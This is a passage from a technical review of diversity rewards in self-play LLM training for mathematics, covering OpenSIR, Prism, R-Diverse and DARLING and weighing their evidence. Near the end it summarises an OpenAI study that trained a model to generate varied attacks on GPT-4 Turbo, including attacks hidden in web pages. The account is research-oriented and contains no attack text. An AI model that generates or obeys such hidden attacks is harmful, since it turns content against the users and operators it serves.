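An experiment in the earlier version gives some reassurance about the labels. Kwan and colleagues replaced the distance reward with a direct reward for new concepts:

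$$r_{\text{con}}(q)=\frac{|C_q|-|C_q\cap C_P|}{3},$$

where *C*_q is the set of concepts in problem *q* and *C*_P is the set of all concepts in the pool. If a problem needs linear programming, inequalities and area, and the pool already covers inequalities and area, the reward is 1/3.

The concept reward led to 6,213 concepts, compared with 5,914 for the embedding reward, and accuracy was almost the same, at 38.26 against 38.42. Under the concept reward, the generator could have raised its count by inventing new names for old concepts, yet the count was only 5% higher. Either the generator didn't do this much, or the embedding reward led to similar variation in names. The accuracy result, which doesn't depend on the labels being right, suggests that the encoder isn't indispensable, because a reward without embeddings helped the solver about as much.

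Kwan and colleagues also checked for repetition by having a separate model, GPT-5, extract concepts from problems written at steps 0, 100 and 200, and from MATH and GSM8K. They then measured how much the sets of concepts overlapped. They measured shared wording with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both kinds of overlap were low with the distance reward and higher without it.

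GPT-5 chose the concepts, so this result doesn't rely on the generator's own labels or on the encoder. It is good evidence that the generator moved on to new material, but not that it covered many topics at once. A generator that wrote only calculus problems at step 100 and only probability problems at step 200 would have almost no overlap between the two steps.

### What human readers found

Kwan and colleagues labelled the topics of 50 problems from each of three checkpoints, copies of the model saved at steps 0, 100 and 200. They used eleven topics, such as algebra, calculus and number theory, and could assign several to one problem. The early problems were mostly arithmetic, algebra and geometry. Calculus and optimisation appeared later, followed by trigonometry, statistics and other areas.

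One co-author prepared the samples and the others labelled them, in mixed sets that also included problems from GSM8K and MATH. Their topic labels were fairly consistent, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 on 20 problems that they all labelled (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). But the labellers knew the project, so they may have recognised the style of late problems even in a mixed set, and their agreement can't rule out a shared bias. Labels from outside readers would be more convincing.

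Fifty problems are also too few to show when a rare topic first appeared. If 2% of the generator's problems are about statistics, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. Statistics could therefore be missing from the sample at step 0 and present at step 200 even if the generator hadn't changed. An increase in a more common topic's share from 10% to 20% would also be hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error of the difference between two samples of 50 would be about 7 points.

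When a problem can have several topic labels, coverage can also seem to widen simply because problems have more parts. A long problem that combines geometry with algebra, for example, counts towards both topics. OpenSIR's problems got longer, partly because of the reward for long solutions. The average question had 207 tokens with that reward and 150 without it. Kwan and colleagues also found more problems about linear programming and optimisation with the length reward. That reward, as well as the distance reward, may therefore have contributed to the new topics in the samples. Human labels for the run without the distance reward could separate the two effects, but there are none.

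The printed examples show how much a topic label can leave out. At step 124, the generator wrote a problem about a farmer with 1,000 square metres of floor space for storage containers. The containers take up 5, 10, 15 or 20 square metres each, and there are at most 50, 40, 30 and 25 of each size. Ten vegetables need containers of various minimum sizes, and the goal is to find how many containers the farmer can use. The solution is to take the smallest first. All the 5- and 10-square-metre containers together fill 650 square metres, and 23 of the 15-square-metre ones fit in the rest, for a total of 113. This selection already meets every vegetable's requirements, so the vegetables don't affect the answer.

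Kwan and colleagues correctly class this as an optimisation problem, but solving it takes little more than division. The mention of vegetables may still have moved its embedding away from those of earlier problems about containers and floor space.

A problem from step 188 is more substantial. It puts the whole numbers from 1 to 3*q* in random order and asks for the expected number of neighbouring pairs that leave the same remainder when divided by 3. For any pair, once the first number is known, *q* − 1 of the other 3*q* − 1 numbers have the same remainder. There are 3*q* − 1 neighbouring pairs, so the expected number is

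$$(3q-1)\cdot\frac{q-1}{3q-1}=q-1.$$

This problem requires probability and the fact that expected values add, neither of which the container problem needs. The probability problem's solve rate was only 0.25, so it earned nothing for solvability. The two examples show that OpenSIR's generator could write both a new story around simple arithmetic and a problem that needs a different method. Kwan and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each kind was.

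### Plots and starting problems

Kwan and colleagues also plot the problems' embeddings in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep points close together if they were close in the original space. The problems form tight clusters without the distance reward, but spread out when it is added and reach areas of the plot that contain no MATH or GSM8K problems.

The plot is weaker evidence than the concept counts. The reward increases with distance between embeddings, so a wider spread mainly shows that training worked as intended. New stories with the same mathematics could also produce that spread. The previously empty areas that the generator reached may represent new mathematics, but they could equally represent kinds of text that don't appear in textbooks. The plotting method also distorts distances between far-apart groups, so the area the points cover isn't a reliable measure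 of variety.

Another test changed the starting problem. One run began with a geometry question about a line segment split into three equal parts, and another with a competition problem about walking speed and time spent in a coffee shop. On the earlier version's benchmarks, these runs averaged 38.67 and 38.81, compared with 38.42 for the run that began with "What is 1+1?". Plots of the final problems overlapped heavily.

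The choice of starting problem therefore seems to matter little, at least for this model, so nobody has to find a good first one. But if very different starting problems lead to the same range of problems, that range probably depends mostly on the rewards and on what the model already knows. OpenSIR may be bringing out topics already within the model's reach, which is still valuable, rather than discovering new ones indefinitely.

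### Comparison with R-Zero

Kwan and colleagues also compared OpenSIR with recent self-play methods, including R-Zero, and found that those methods improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it on the same models. They attribute this to generated problems that cluster around familiar concepts. In their view, a repetition penalty like R-Zero's isn't enough because it doesn't encourage the generator to explore.

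The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. R-Zero also aims for a solve rate of 0.5 instead of 0.7, trains two separate copies of the model, uses a fixed prompt and has no reward for long solutions. Any of these could contribute to the difference. The solve-rate target alone could matter a lot, since lowering OpenSIR's acceptable range removed most of its benefit. Huang and colleagues also reported R-Zero's gains on base models, which have had no training as assistants, while Kwan and colleagues make their claim about models that already had that training and may have less room to improve. The ablation is much better evidence about the distance reward because it leaves the rest of OpenSIR in place.

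Li and colleagues compared their system, R-Diverse, with R-Zero, Absolute Zero and two other self-play methods, but not with OpenSIR. Their experiments therefore don't show how OpenSIR's distance reward compares with R-Diverse's combination of average and closest similarity. The experiments also don't test Li and colleagues' objection that a nearest-distance rule can miss a crowded topic.

There is also no run with a second encoder. Replacing the distance reward with a concept reward shows that another measure can work, but it doesn't test whether another encoder would.

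### The 500-step run

The standard runs stop at step 200, too early to show whether topic coverage lasts, so Kwan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct once for 500 steps. Accuracy kept rising past step 200, then levelled off near 33%. By about step 300, the range of topics in the problems had narrowed, even though the distance reward was still in use. The earlier version put this change at around step 350 and called its examination of the problems preliminary, so the exact step isn't important. With only one run, it is also unclear how often this narrowing would happen.

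Kwan and colleagues suggest in the earlier version that the model had by then explored most major topics, and that the diversity reward may become less effective over long training. They don't establish why. One conjecture is that the distance reward loses influence as the pool of past problems fills and every new problem on a familiar topic has a close neighbour.

A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the embeddings of the problems that the generator can write are spread evenly over a region with *D* dimensions. The typical angle θ between a new problem and its nearest neighbour in a pool of *N* problems is then proportional to *N*^(−1/*D*). For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so the distance reward shrinks as

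$$1-\cos\theta\;\propto\;N^{-2/D}.$$

If the pool grows by the same number of problems at each step, it is 20 times as large at step 200 as at step 10. With *D* = 10, the reward falls by 45% over that period. Between steps 200 and 300, the pool grows by only 50% and the reward falls by another 8%. *D* = 10 is a guess, but most of the decline happens early for any value of *D*, when topic coverage was apparently still widening. A full pool therefore doesn't by itself explain a change at around step 300.

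A large pool of past problems also wouldn't stop the generator from exploring. A problem on a new topic would have no close neighbours in the pool, so it would still earn a large reward and stand out in its group. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model writes, so if the generator never tries a problem in, say, graph theory, the reward available for one has no effect. The pool would therefore matter most once the generator had visited every topic it was likely to try.

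At that point, the nearest-distance rule does little to keep topics in balance. The first problem on a topic gets a large reward, but once the topic has enough problems to provide close neighbours, a few thousand more barely lower the reward. The generator would therefore get little more for returning to a lightly used topic than for repeating a heavily used one. Small differences in solvability and solution length could then determine which topics it used most. OpenSIR's penalty for moving away from the starting model would do little to limit this shift, because its coefficient is 0.0001, a hundredth of R-Zero's. This would explain why the problems became narrower than before, rather than just stopping broadening.

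Comparing each new problem with a fixed-size random sample from the pool would help to test the idea. The distance reward would then not shrink just because the pool had grown. Heavily used topics would also make up more of the sample, so repeating one would usually earn a smaller reward than returning to a rare topic. If the problems still narrowed at around step 300, the more likely cause would be that the generator had run out of topics to try.

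## Does rewarding rarely visited clusters widen topic coverage?

Once every topic has some problems in the pool, a nearest-distance reward does little to keep topics in balance. Prism encourages balance directly by giving higher rewards to problems in clusters that the generator has rarely visited. In the one published test, Prism's generator spread its problems over many more clusters than R-Zero's did. However, the test measured coverage with the same clusters that Prism used for its reward, and the solver's accuracy gain was small enough to be due to chance.

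### How Prism differs from R-Zero

Vaibhav Mishra introduced Prism in March 2026 in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*. Prism keeps R-Zero's alternation between generator and solver but changes the generator's reward and the model the generator starts from each round. All experiments use Qwen3-4B-Base and run for four rounds.

The reward uses the fixed map of 128 clusters described earlier, which Mishra built from the MATH dataset with the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Every cluster starts with a visit count of 1. With each batch, that count shrinks by 1% and then grows by 0.01 for each new problem in the cluster. Because the counts carry over between rounds, an overused topic doesn't regain its bonus just because a new round begins.

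Prism's reward favors unvisited clusters mildly at first, and strongly if the generator keeps crowding one cluster. Suppose each batch has 128 problems, 50 of them fall in one cluster, and the mean count stays at 1. After the first batch, the crowded cluster has a count of 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49, and an unvisited one has 0.99. Prism multiplies the difficulty reward by 1 + 5*d*, where *d* is the exponential of minus the count divided by the mean. The multiplier is 2.13 for the crowded cluster and 2.86 for the unvisited one, a ratio of 1.3. If the generator kept this up for all 24 of its training steps, the counts would reach 11.5 and 0.79, and the multipliers would be 1.00 and 3.28. The unvisited cluster's multiplier would still be well below the maximum of 6, because its count would have fallen only from 1 to 0.79.

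In R-Zero, each round's generator continues from the previous round's, while Prism discards the old generator and starts again from the latest solver. Mishra does this so that the new generator has the solver's current ability and doesn't inherit the narrowness of earlier generators.

The restart could also do harm by making the two roles more alike. Huang and colleagues tested an extreme case, a version of R-Zero in which one model plays both roles. After three rounds, it averaged 45.57 in mathematics, compared with 49.12 for the usual two models, and only 32.6% of its reference answers were correct, compared with 48.8%. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Prism still trains two separate models within each round, so any such effect should be weaker, but Mishra doesn't report how many of Prism's reference answers were correct.

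### Coverage of the 128 clusters

To measure coverage, Mishra assigned problems from the untrained base model, R-Zero and Prism to the 128 clusters and compared how evenly each set was spread. One of the measures is entropy. If a share *p*ₖ of the problems falls in cluster *k*, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_{k} p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the effective number of clusters, which is the number of equally used clusters that would have the same entropy. If two clusters each hold half the problems, the entropy is 1 bit and the effective number is 2. If one holds 90% of the problems, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the effective number to 1.4, although both clusters are still in use.

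| Measure | Base model | R-Zero | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active clusters | 89 | 65 | 107 |
| Entropy (bits) | 4.96 | 3.71 | 5.81 |
| Effective number of clusters | 31 | 13 | 56 |
| Share in the ten fullest clusters | 61.2% | 79.5% | 42.4% |

By this measure, training with R-Zero cut the base model's coverage by more than half, while training with Prism nearly doubled it. The gap is wider in the effective numbers than in the counts of active clusters, because a cluster presumably counts as active even if it holds only one problem.

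Even the MATH problems themselves would have an effective number below 128, because *k*-means doesn't make clusters equal in size, so 128 isn't a natural target. The MATH problems' own score would be a useful comparison, but Mishra doesn't give it.

The three samples also seem to differ in size. R-Zero's fullest cluster held 951 problems, which Mishra describes as nearly 50 times the mean, so the mean was about 19 and the sample had about 2,450 problems. The base model's sample must have been smaller. With 61.2% of its problems in ten clusters and 39 clusters empty, the standard deviation of the counts must be at least 1.57% of the sample size. The reported standard deviation is 33.3, so the sample had at most about 2,120 problems. For Prism, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3,500.

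A larger sample usually reaches more clusters, so part of Prism's lead over the base model in active clusters could come from its larger sample. Sample size can't explain R-Zero's decline, because R-Zero reached fewer clusters than the base model despite its larger sample. Entropy and the share held by the ten fullest clusters are less sensitive to sample size than the number of active clusters.

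### What the problems looked like

R-Zero's fullest cluster held about 39% of its problems. According to Mishra, nearly all of them were versions of one question about dividing polynomials. Four of the five printed examples ask for the smallest *n* such that 1 + *x* + … + *x*ⁿ is divisible by a given polynomial. A single identity solves all four:

$$1+x+\cdots+x^n=\frac{x^{n+1}-1}{x-1}.$$

The sum is divisible by *x*² + *x* + 1 when *n* + 1 is a multiple of 3, by *x*³ + *x*² + *x* + 1 when it is a multiple of 4, and by *x*⁴ + 1 when it is a multiple of 8. The smallest values of *n* are 2, 3 and 7, respectively. Two of the four examples use the same divisor, and one of those requires the answer modulo 1000, which is still 2.

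The fifth example looks like the others but has no solution. The problem is to find when *x*ⁿ + 1 is divisible by *x*² + *x* + 1. The roots of *x*² + *x* + 1 are cube roots of 1, and no power of a cube root of 1 equals −1.

Prism's five printed examples are much more varied. They involve the area of an extended triangle, arrangements of letters, a linear equation, the remainder when 7²⁰⁰³ is divided by 25, and the fewest coins worth 3 and 7 units that add up to 100. These need clearly different methods, which is evidence of breadth that doesn't depend on an encoder. But Mishra chose the examples to illustrate a contrast, so they can't show how varied Prism's problems typically are.

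Problems can be varied in this sense without being original. The question about letters, which asks for arrangements of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels next to each other, is a standard counting exercise, and the linear equation is a routine one that takes a few lines. Prism can reward either problem as long as the solver's answers agree often enough and the cluster isn't crowded.

### Measuring a reward with itself

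Prism measures coverage with the same encoder and 128 clusters that it uses to compute the reward. The generator was rewarded for putting problems in rarely visited clusters, and the coverage scores confirm that it learned to do so. They don't show that it covered more mathematics.

Generated problems can spread across more clusters without covering more topics if the encoder sorts them partly by their stories. If retellings of the chickens-and-rabbits problem landed in four different clusters, the effective number of clusters would rise without any new mathematics, and so would a coverage score based on the same clusters. Mishra acknowledges this limitation and says that a different encoder, or a measure without embeddings, would strengthen the analysis.

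Neither the base model nor R-Zero was trained on these clusters, so using them to compare the two is not circular. The encoder may still have sorted some of their problems badly, but neither generator was rewarded for exploiting its mistakes. The fall from 31 effective clusters to 13 is therefore stronger evidence that topic coverage collapsed than the rise to 56 is that Prism restored it. The polynomial problems also support the finding of collapse.

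Some of Prism's wider coverage may also come from the restarts rather than the reward. Because of the restarts, each of Prism's generators gets only six training steps as a generator. In Mishra's set-up, R-Zero's generator has had 24 by the fourth round, so it has had more time to narrow its range of topics. Mishra trained Prism with only the reward and with only the restart, but reports only the accuracy of these versions, so how much each contributes to coverage is unknown.

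### An independent check

A better test would compare equal numbers of valid problems from the same round of each system, including the versions with only one of Prism's two changes. Invalid problems would be left out because a question with no answer can still occupy a cluster. A second encoder, preferably from another family of models, could then group the problems into new clusters that weren't used in training. People or a strong language model could also label the method each problem needs, without knowing which system wrote it. These labels would be more informative, since a second encoder might also group problems by their stories rather than their methods.

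Mishra has released Prism's code and models, along with Prism-Math, a dataset of about 100,000 of its problems. R-Zero's code is also public, so other researchers could run this test without designing a new system.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* shows the value of using several measures. It tests a remedy that acts on the generator's vocabulary rather than its reward, so none of its measures is also a training target. One of them, the Vendi score, gives an effective number of distinct problems without using clusters. Calculating it means dividing the matrix of similarities between all pairs of problems by the number of problems, then taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. The score is 1.84 for the earlier three-entry embeddings of problems about trains, cyclists and seated guests, because the trains and cyclists count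 as little more than one type and the guests add most of another.

The Vendi score was about 15 effective types higher with the remedy. The average cosine distance between problems rose by only 4% to 6%, while a measure based on whether one problem logically implies or contradicts another rose by 19% to 68%. Because the improvement varies so much by measure, a single coverage score for Prism leaves the size of its effect uncertain, even apart from the circularity.

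### Accuracy on mathematics tests

Wider coverage is useful mainly if the solver learns more from it. Mishra reports the following scores:

| Test | R-Zero | Prism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.12 | 93.45 | 1.33 |
| MATH-500 | 79.60 | 81.02 | 1.42 |
| AMC | 57.27 | 61.25 | 3.98 |
| Minerva Math | 52.94 | 56.62 | 3.68 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.59 | 45.58 | 0.99 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.40 | 16.77 | 3.37 |
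| AIME 2025 | 9.60 | 12.92 | 3.32 |

Prism averaged 52.5, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. In a comparison with several other self-play systems, Prism had the highest score on six of the seven tests. The exception was AIME 2025, where SPICE, which writes problems from web documents, scored 19.10.

Mishra argues that if a lack of variety is holding the solver back, a wider curriculum should help most on the hardest tests. The results only partly fit this prediction. The gains are larger on AMC and AIME than on school-level GSM8K, where there is little room to improve, but the smallest gain is on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Some of the larger gains also amount to few extra correct answers. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 3.37 points is about one more correct answer, and the gain on Minerva Math is ten more out of 272.

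### The R-Zero scores

The comparison also depends on the source of the R-Zero scores. Mishra says they come from a new implementation trained under the same conditions as Prism, but all seven match Huang and colleagues' published scores to two decimal places. Five also match the R-Zero scores in Li and colleagues' R-Diverse table, which differs only on the two AIME tests. A new training run would be unlikely to reproduce all seven scores exactly, especially as the published AMC and AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

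The polynomial problems come from a version of R-Zero that Mishra trained, but the accuracy scores may not come from that run. If they are the scores Huang and colleagues published, Prism's solver had more training than R-Zero's, with 80 steps over four rounds compared with 45 over three, and a learning rate five times as high. More training might not have helped R-Zero, whose average fell from 49.07 to 46.52 in a fourth round.

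The R-Zero baseline varies when other groups try to reproduce it. With the same base model, Yu and colleagues obtained 74.8 on MATH-500, and Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) obtained 72.6 in *SPICE*. The highest and lowest R-Zero scores are 7 points apart, about five times Prism's lead on this test.

Differences in evaluation probably account for some of that spread. For the untrained base model on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues report 87.79, while Liu and colleagues report 72.6, which also appears in Mishra's table. R-Zero appears to gain 19.5 points when measured from the lower figure, but only 4.3 from the higher one. A fair comparison would need one group to train and evaluate both systems in the same way, several times each.

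### The reward and the restart

Mishra also tested Prism's two changes separately on MATH-500:

| Start of each round | Without the cluster reward | With the cluster reward |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generator | 79.60 | 80.46 |
| Latest solver | 79.12 | 81.02 |

The reward raises accuracy by 0.86 points when the generator continues from its previous version and by 1.90 points when it restarts from the solver. Restarting lowers accuracy by 0.48 points without the reward but raises it by 0.56 points with it. Mishra concludes that the two changes work best together because the restart gives the generator an unbiased starting point and the reward encourages it to explore.

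All these differences could be noise. A MATH-500 score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, although comparing versions on the same problems can reduce the error. If two versions got different results on 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. A gain of 0.86 points would be well within that, and even a gain of 1.90 would be less than one and a half standard errors. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty, and Mishra doesn't report repeated runs.

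The 79.60 in the first cell is also the published R-Zero score. If it comes from Huang and colleagues' run, the 0.86-point gain compares models trained under different conditions, and the second row is a cleaner test of the reward. Even in that row, rarity may not explain the whole gain, because Prism's reward also moves the preferred solve rate from 0.5 to 0.75 and drops the penalty for shared wording.

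The choice of weight may also favour Prism, because the full system's 81.02 is the best of the four scores in the earlier test of that weight, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true accuracy. It is also unclear how the scores of 80.46, 79.12 and 81.02 were calculated, since a single pass over 500 problems can only produce multiples of 0.2. They may be averages over several passes, but the listed settings specify greedy decoding, which normally means one answer per problem.

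The experiment doesn't show whether the reward helps the solver, because the results are compatible with either a gain of a few points or no gain.

### The limits of a fixed map

Mishra says the map was built from about 12,500 problems in the MATH training set, but 12,500 is the size of the whole dataset, which was originally split into 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Another common split uses 12,000 for training and keeps the other 500 as MATH-500. If the map used all 12,500, it included the MATH-500 questions. Any effect on the accuracy scores would probably be small, because those questions are only 4% of the dataset and Prism uses them only to position the clusters.

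A more important limit is that the map covers only the subjects in MATH. There are seven, from prealgebra to precalculus, with no section for calculus, statistics or graph theory. A generator's first calculus problem would join the nearest cluster, perhaps one for functions or polynomials. If that cluster had three times the mean count, the problem's multiplier would be only 1.25, even though the topic was new. OpenSIR's distance reward could be much larger for the same problem.

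The coverage scores have the same flaw. They can count new stories as new topics, and they can also miss new topics. If Prism's generator moved from geometry into several areas of calculus, for example, its problems might all fall in a few clusters for functions, and its coverage would appear to shrink.

Mishra proposes replacing the fixed map with one that splits clusters or adds new ones as the generator's problems change. Calculus could then get its own cluster and earn the full bonus. But if the encoder groups problems by story, each new story could also get its own cluster, and the generator could keep earning the bonus by putting the same mathematics into new stories.

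## Does comparing solutions instead of wording expose repeats?

Splitting topics into finer clusters doesn't help if the encoder groups problems by their stories. R-Diverse (Li et al., released February 2026, presented at ICML 2026) uses a code model to turn each problem into a short program that solves it, then embeds the program instead of the problem's text.

With this method, the solver kept improving for five rounds, and the generator repeated itself less than R-Zero's did. But more than half of its new problems were repeats by a strict standard. The experiments also only loosely separate the effect of the programs from the effect of remembering earlier rounds.

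### From problem to program

The prompt for the code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, asks for a single Python function without comments. The numbers in the problem become default arguments, and the variables get names like *x* and *y*, because a name like "apple" would carry the story into the program. Under these rules, the earlier problems about two trains and two pumps could both become

```
def solver(n1=300, n2=60, n3=90):
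    return n1 / (n2 + n3)
```

Identical programs have identical embeddings, whatever the encoder. The encoder (Jina-Code-Embeddings-1.5B) matters when programs differ in their numbers or in small choices of syntax.

This step should also remove some padding. One worked example in the prompt is a velocity problem that gives a distance, a time and an irrelevant voltage, and its sample answer leaves out the voltage.

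But the comparison depends on the quality of the programs. A problem asking for the smallest number with some property could become a loop that tests 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two such loops look alike even if the properties come from different areas of mathematics. A reworded problem might also become a loop even if the original became a formula. Li and colleagues say that imperfect programs usually keep the structure of the solution, but they don't report how often equivalent problems get similar programs. The chickens-and-rabbits problem is one of the prompt's worked examples, so success on it would be weak evidence.

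The programs don't test validity either, because the code model is prompted to guess the intended meaning of a flawed problem. A problem with no answer can therefore count as new. Li and colleagues print five number theory problems from successive rounds to illustrate rising difficulty, and two of them are impossible. The first is to find the smallest *n* such that *n*² has twice as many divisors as *n*. Twice a whole number is even, but a square always has an odd number of divisors. In the last, a certain whole number must leave a prime remainder when divided by every divisor of *n*. No *n* qualifies, because 1 is always a divisor and leaves remainder 0.

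### The penalty for similar programs

R-Diverse stores the program embeddings of suitable problems from earlier rounds. For a new problem *q*, let *S*_max be its highest cosine similarity to any stored embedding and *S*_mean its average similarity to all of them. The history penalty is

$$P(q)=\tfrac12\,[S_{\max}-0.5]_+ + \tfrac12\,[S_{\text{mean}}-0.25]_+,$$

where [*x*]₊ is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise.

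The highest similarity detects a repeat of a single problem, and the average pushes the generator away from crowded regions. In the earlier example with embeddings in a plane, the candidates at 55° and 125° tied under the nearest-distance rule. Here their penalties differ, at 0.40 and 0.16 respectively, because the candidate at 125° is much farther from the three algebra problems.

Adding the two terms only partly fixes the weakness of averages. The near-copy at 95° gets a penalty of 0.28, still less than the new problem's 0.40. Placing the embeddings in a plane exaggerates this effect. Real program embeddings probably have average similarities in a narrower range, so the closest match would account for more of the difference in penalties.

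A problem below both thresholds receives no penalty, which has the same effect as capping a novelty bonus. The full reward is the difficulty term min(*s*, 1 − *s*), minus this penalty, minus a batch penalty like R-Zero's but with program embeddings instead of BLEU.

Suppose an exact copy has an average similarity of 0.45, and a new problem has a highest similarity of 0.70 and an average of 0.35. Their history penalties are 0.35 and 0.15. If their batch penalties are equal, a copy with the ideal solve rate of 0.5 earns the same reward as a new problem with a solve rate of 0.3. Copying therefore carries a large penalty, but a copy of ideal difficulty can still earn a higher reward than a new problem that is much too hard.

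Even with the extra model, a round of training took about 6 hours on eight H20 processors, compared with 7.5 hours for R-Zero. Part of the speedup came from dropping the slow BLEU clustering, and part from unrelated changes to the generator's training.

### Five rounds of training

On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's average score on seven mathematics tests rose in every round. R-Zero's average reached 49.1 after three rounds but fell to 42.9 after five, close to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Diverse was 1.6 points ahead after three rounds, so most of its final lead of nearly 10 points came from R-Zero's decline.

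| Round | R-Diverse's average | AIME 2025 | Average of the other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.58 | 6.15 | 48.65 |
| 1 | 48.98 | 11.67 | 55.20 |
| 2 | 50.07 | 2.19 | 58.05 |
| 3 | 50.68 | 6.25 | 58.08 |
| 4 | 51.63 | 16.04 | 57.56 |
| 5 | 52.59 | 11.04 | 59.51 |

The steady rise depends partly on AIME 2025, a test of 30 problems on which the scores swung widely. Without it, the average was flat from the second round to the third, dipped in the fourth and rose again in the fifth. The average did not collapse with or without that test. With the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse reached 56.5 after five rounds and R-Zero ended at 53.1.

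With the penalties, the generator still produced problems of the right difficulty. Li and colleagues took 200 problems from each round and had GPT-4o supply the reference answers. In every round, the previous round's solver got between 47% and 51% of them right. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 47.5% on the first round's problems to 39.0% on the fifth's, so the problems were also getting harder.

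### How many problems were still repeats

GPT-4o judged 59% of R-Diverse's new problems equivalent to earlier ones at the start and 53% at the end, while R-Zero's share rose from 71% to 84%. Comparing new programs with a long history of earlier ones apparently reduced repetition a lot, but over half of the new problems were still repeats.

Under GPT-4o's strict definition, a harder problem on a familiar concept can count as a duplicate and still be good practice, so the 53% doesn't mean half the problems were useless.

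The way stored problems were chosen for GPT-4o may also favour R-Diverse. GPT-4o was given only the three whose embeddings were closest to the new problem's. If a generator learned to write repeats whose programs looked new, the matching originals might not be among those three. Training against program embeddings could have taught R-Diverse's generator to do this, whereas R-Zero's generator had no such training. Using an unrelated encoder to choose the three problems would make the test fairer.

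Li and colleagues also report that R-Diverse's program embeddings became less similar to each other and to those in the history. This mainly confirms that the generator learned to avoid the penalty. The generator's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next word is, rose from 0.64 to 0.94 while R-Zero's stayed low, but more varied wording would also raise entropy.

### Programs, embeddings and history

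Li and colleagues removed parts of R-Diverse one at a time to find out which ones matter. The variant without the program step averaged 50.79 in mathematics, 1.80 below the full system. This variant is the closest to ordinary text embeddings, but they don't say what it embeds or which encoder it uses. The full method applies an encoder to a program, so removing the program leaves an encoder applied to the problem's text. If they kept the encoder built for code, a good text encoder might do better.

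The variant without embeddings scored 51.05, a loss of 1.54, and presumably measures word overlap between programs. Removing both steps gave 50.50, presumably with word overlap between the problems themselves. On this reading, the four results form a grid:

| What the penalties compare | Word overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the problem | 50.50 | 50.79 |
| Program | 51.05 | 52.59 |

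Compared with counting shared words in the problem text, embedding the text gained only 0.29 points, and counting shared words in the programs gained 0.55. Embedding the programs gained 2.09. This fits the idea that an encoder is most useful when its input leaves out the problem's story.

However, the differences are small. AIME 2025 scores varied by nearly 14 points between rounds, enough to move the seven-test average by 2 points. The thresholds could also matter. Only near-copies have a BLEU score above 0.5, so a history penalty based on BLEU would rarely apply at that threshold. Li and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the threshold for BLEU.

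The history had a larger effect on accuracy. Removing both the history penalty and the replay of old problems lowered accuracy by 2.97 points, compared with 2.71 for removing only the penalty and 1.41 for removing only the replay. Dropping either the highest or the average similarity from the penalty lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so keeping only one of them was little better than having no history penalty. This supports using both, though noise could again explain the difference.

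The variant without history or replay scored 49.62. If it also trained for five rounds, it finished 6.7 points above R-Zero while comparing problems only within a batch. Most of R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero in the fifth round would then come from comparing programs within the batch, or from some other difference between the two implementations.

### Removing the story from an embedding

A program could instead embed the original text and then remove the unwanted differences. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) for a model that wrote attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Each attack had a given goal, such as making GPT-4 Turbo include a certain phrase in its answer. The goals already varied, so the team wanted to reward only differences in style, meaning the tactic or form of the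 attack.

They embedded the goals separately and found the directions that these embeddings span. If *P* is the projection onto those directions, the style part of an attack's embedding φ is

$$\phi_{\text{style}}=\phi-P\phi.$$

The reward is one minus the highest cosine similarity between this style part and those of earlier attacks on the same goal.

The same idea could in principle remove stories from mathematics problems. Suppose the four entries of an embedding stand for animals, vehicles, simultaneous equations and counting selections. The chickens-and-rabbits problem is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), its motorcycle version is (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), and the problem about selecting animals for a show is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). The motorcycle version is 0.64 from the original, and the selection problem is 0.36 from it. Removing the first two entries changes these distances to 0 and 1, so the motorcycle version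 is now closer to the original, as it should be.

Real embeddings may not keep story and method in separate directions. Finding the story directions would also require texts that describe only the story. Beutel and colleagues had the equivalent of these texts, because each attack's goal was a separate text.

In Beutel and colleagues' experiments, removing the goal directions raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 for attacks hidden in web pages and other outside text, and from 0.38 to 0.48 for requests meant to draw out unsafe answers. Overall diversity stayed at 0.20 in the first case and fell from 0.15 to 0.14 in the second. The success rate fell by 7 percentage points in both, though results varied a lot across the three training runs. The style scores use the same projection as the reward, so they aren't independent evidence that the tactics became more varied. However, Beutel and colleagues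 also read the attacks and found them more varied.

### A trained judge of equivalence

Another option is to train a classifier to decide whether two texts differ in the way that matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in DARLING, their method for rewarding answers that are both good and varied. For mathematics, they collected solutions from eight models and had Llama-3.3-70B label whether two solutions to a problem used different strategies. They then trained an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, to predict the labels. It agreed with Llama on 89% of 200 new pairs, which doesn't show how often mathematicians would agree with it.

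DARLING gives each solution a diversity score, which is the share of the other solutions in its group that the classifier labels as different. It multiplies this score by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is incorrect. On four competition tests, Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way answered correctly 26.9% of the time, compared with 23.4% when trained using GRPO without a diversity reward. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 61.0% of the problems at least once after DARLING training and 53.4% after GRPO training.

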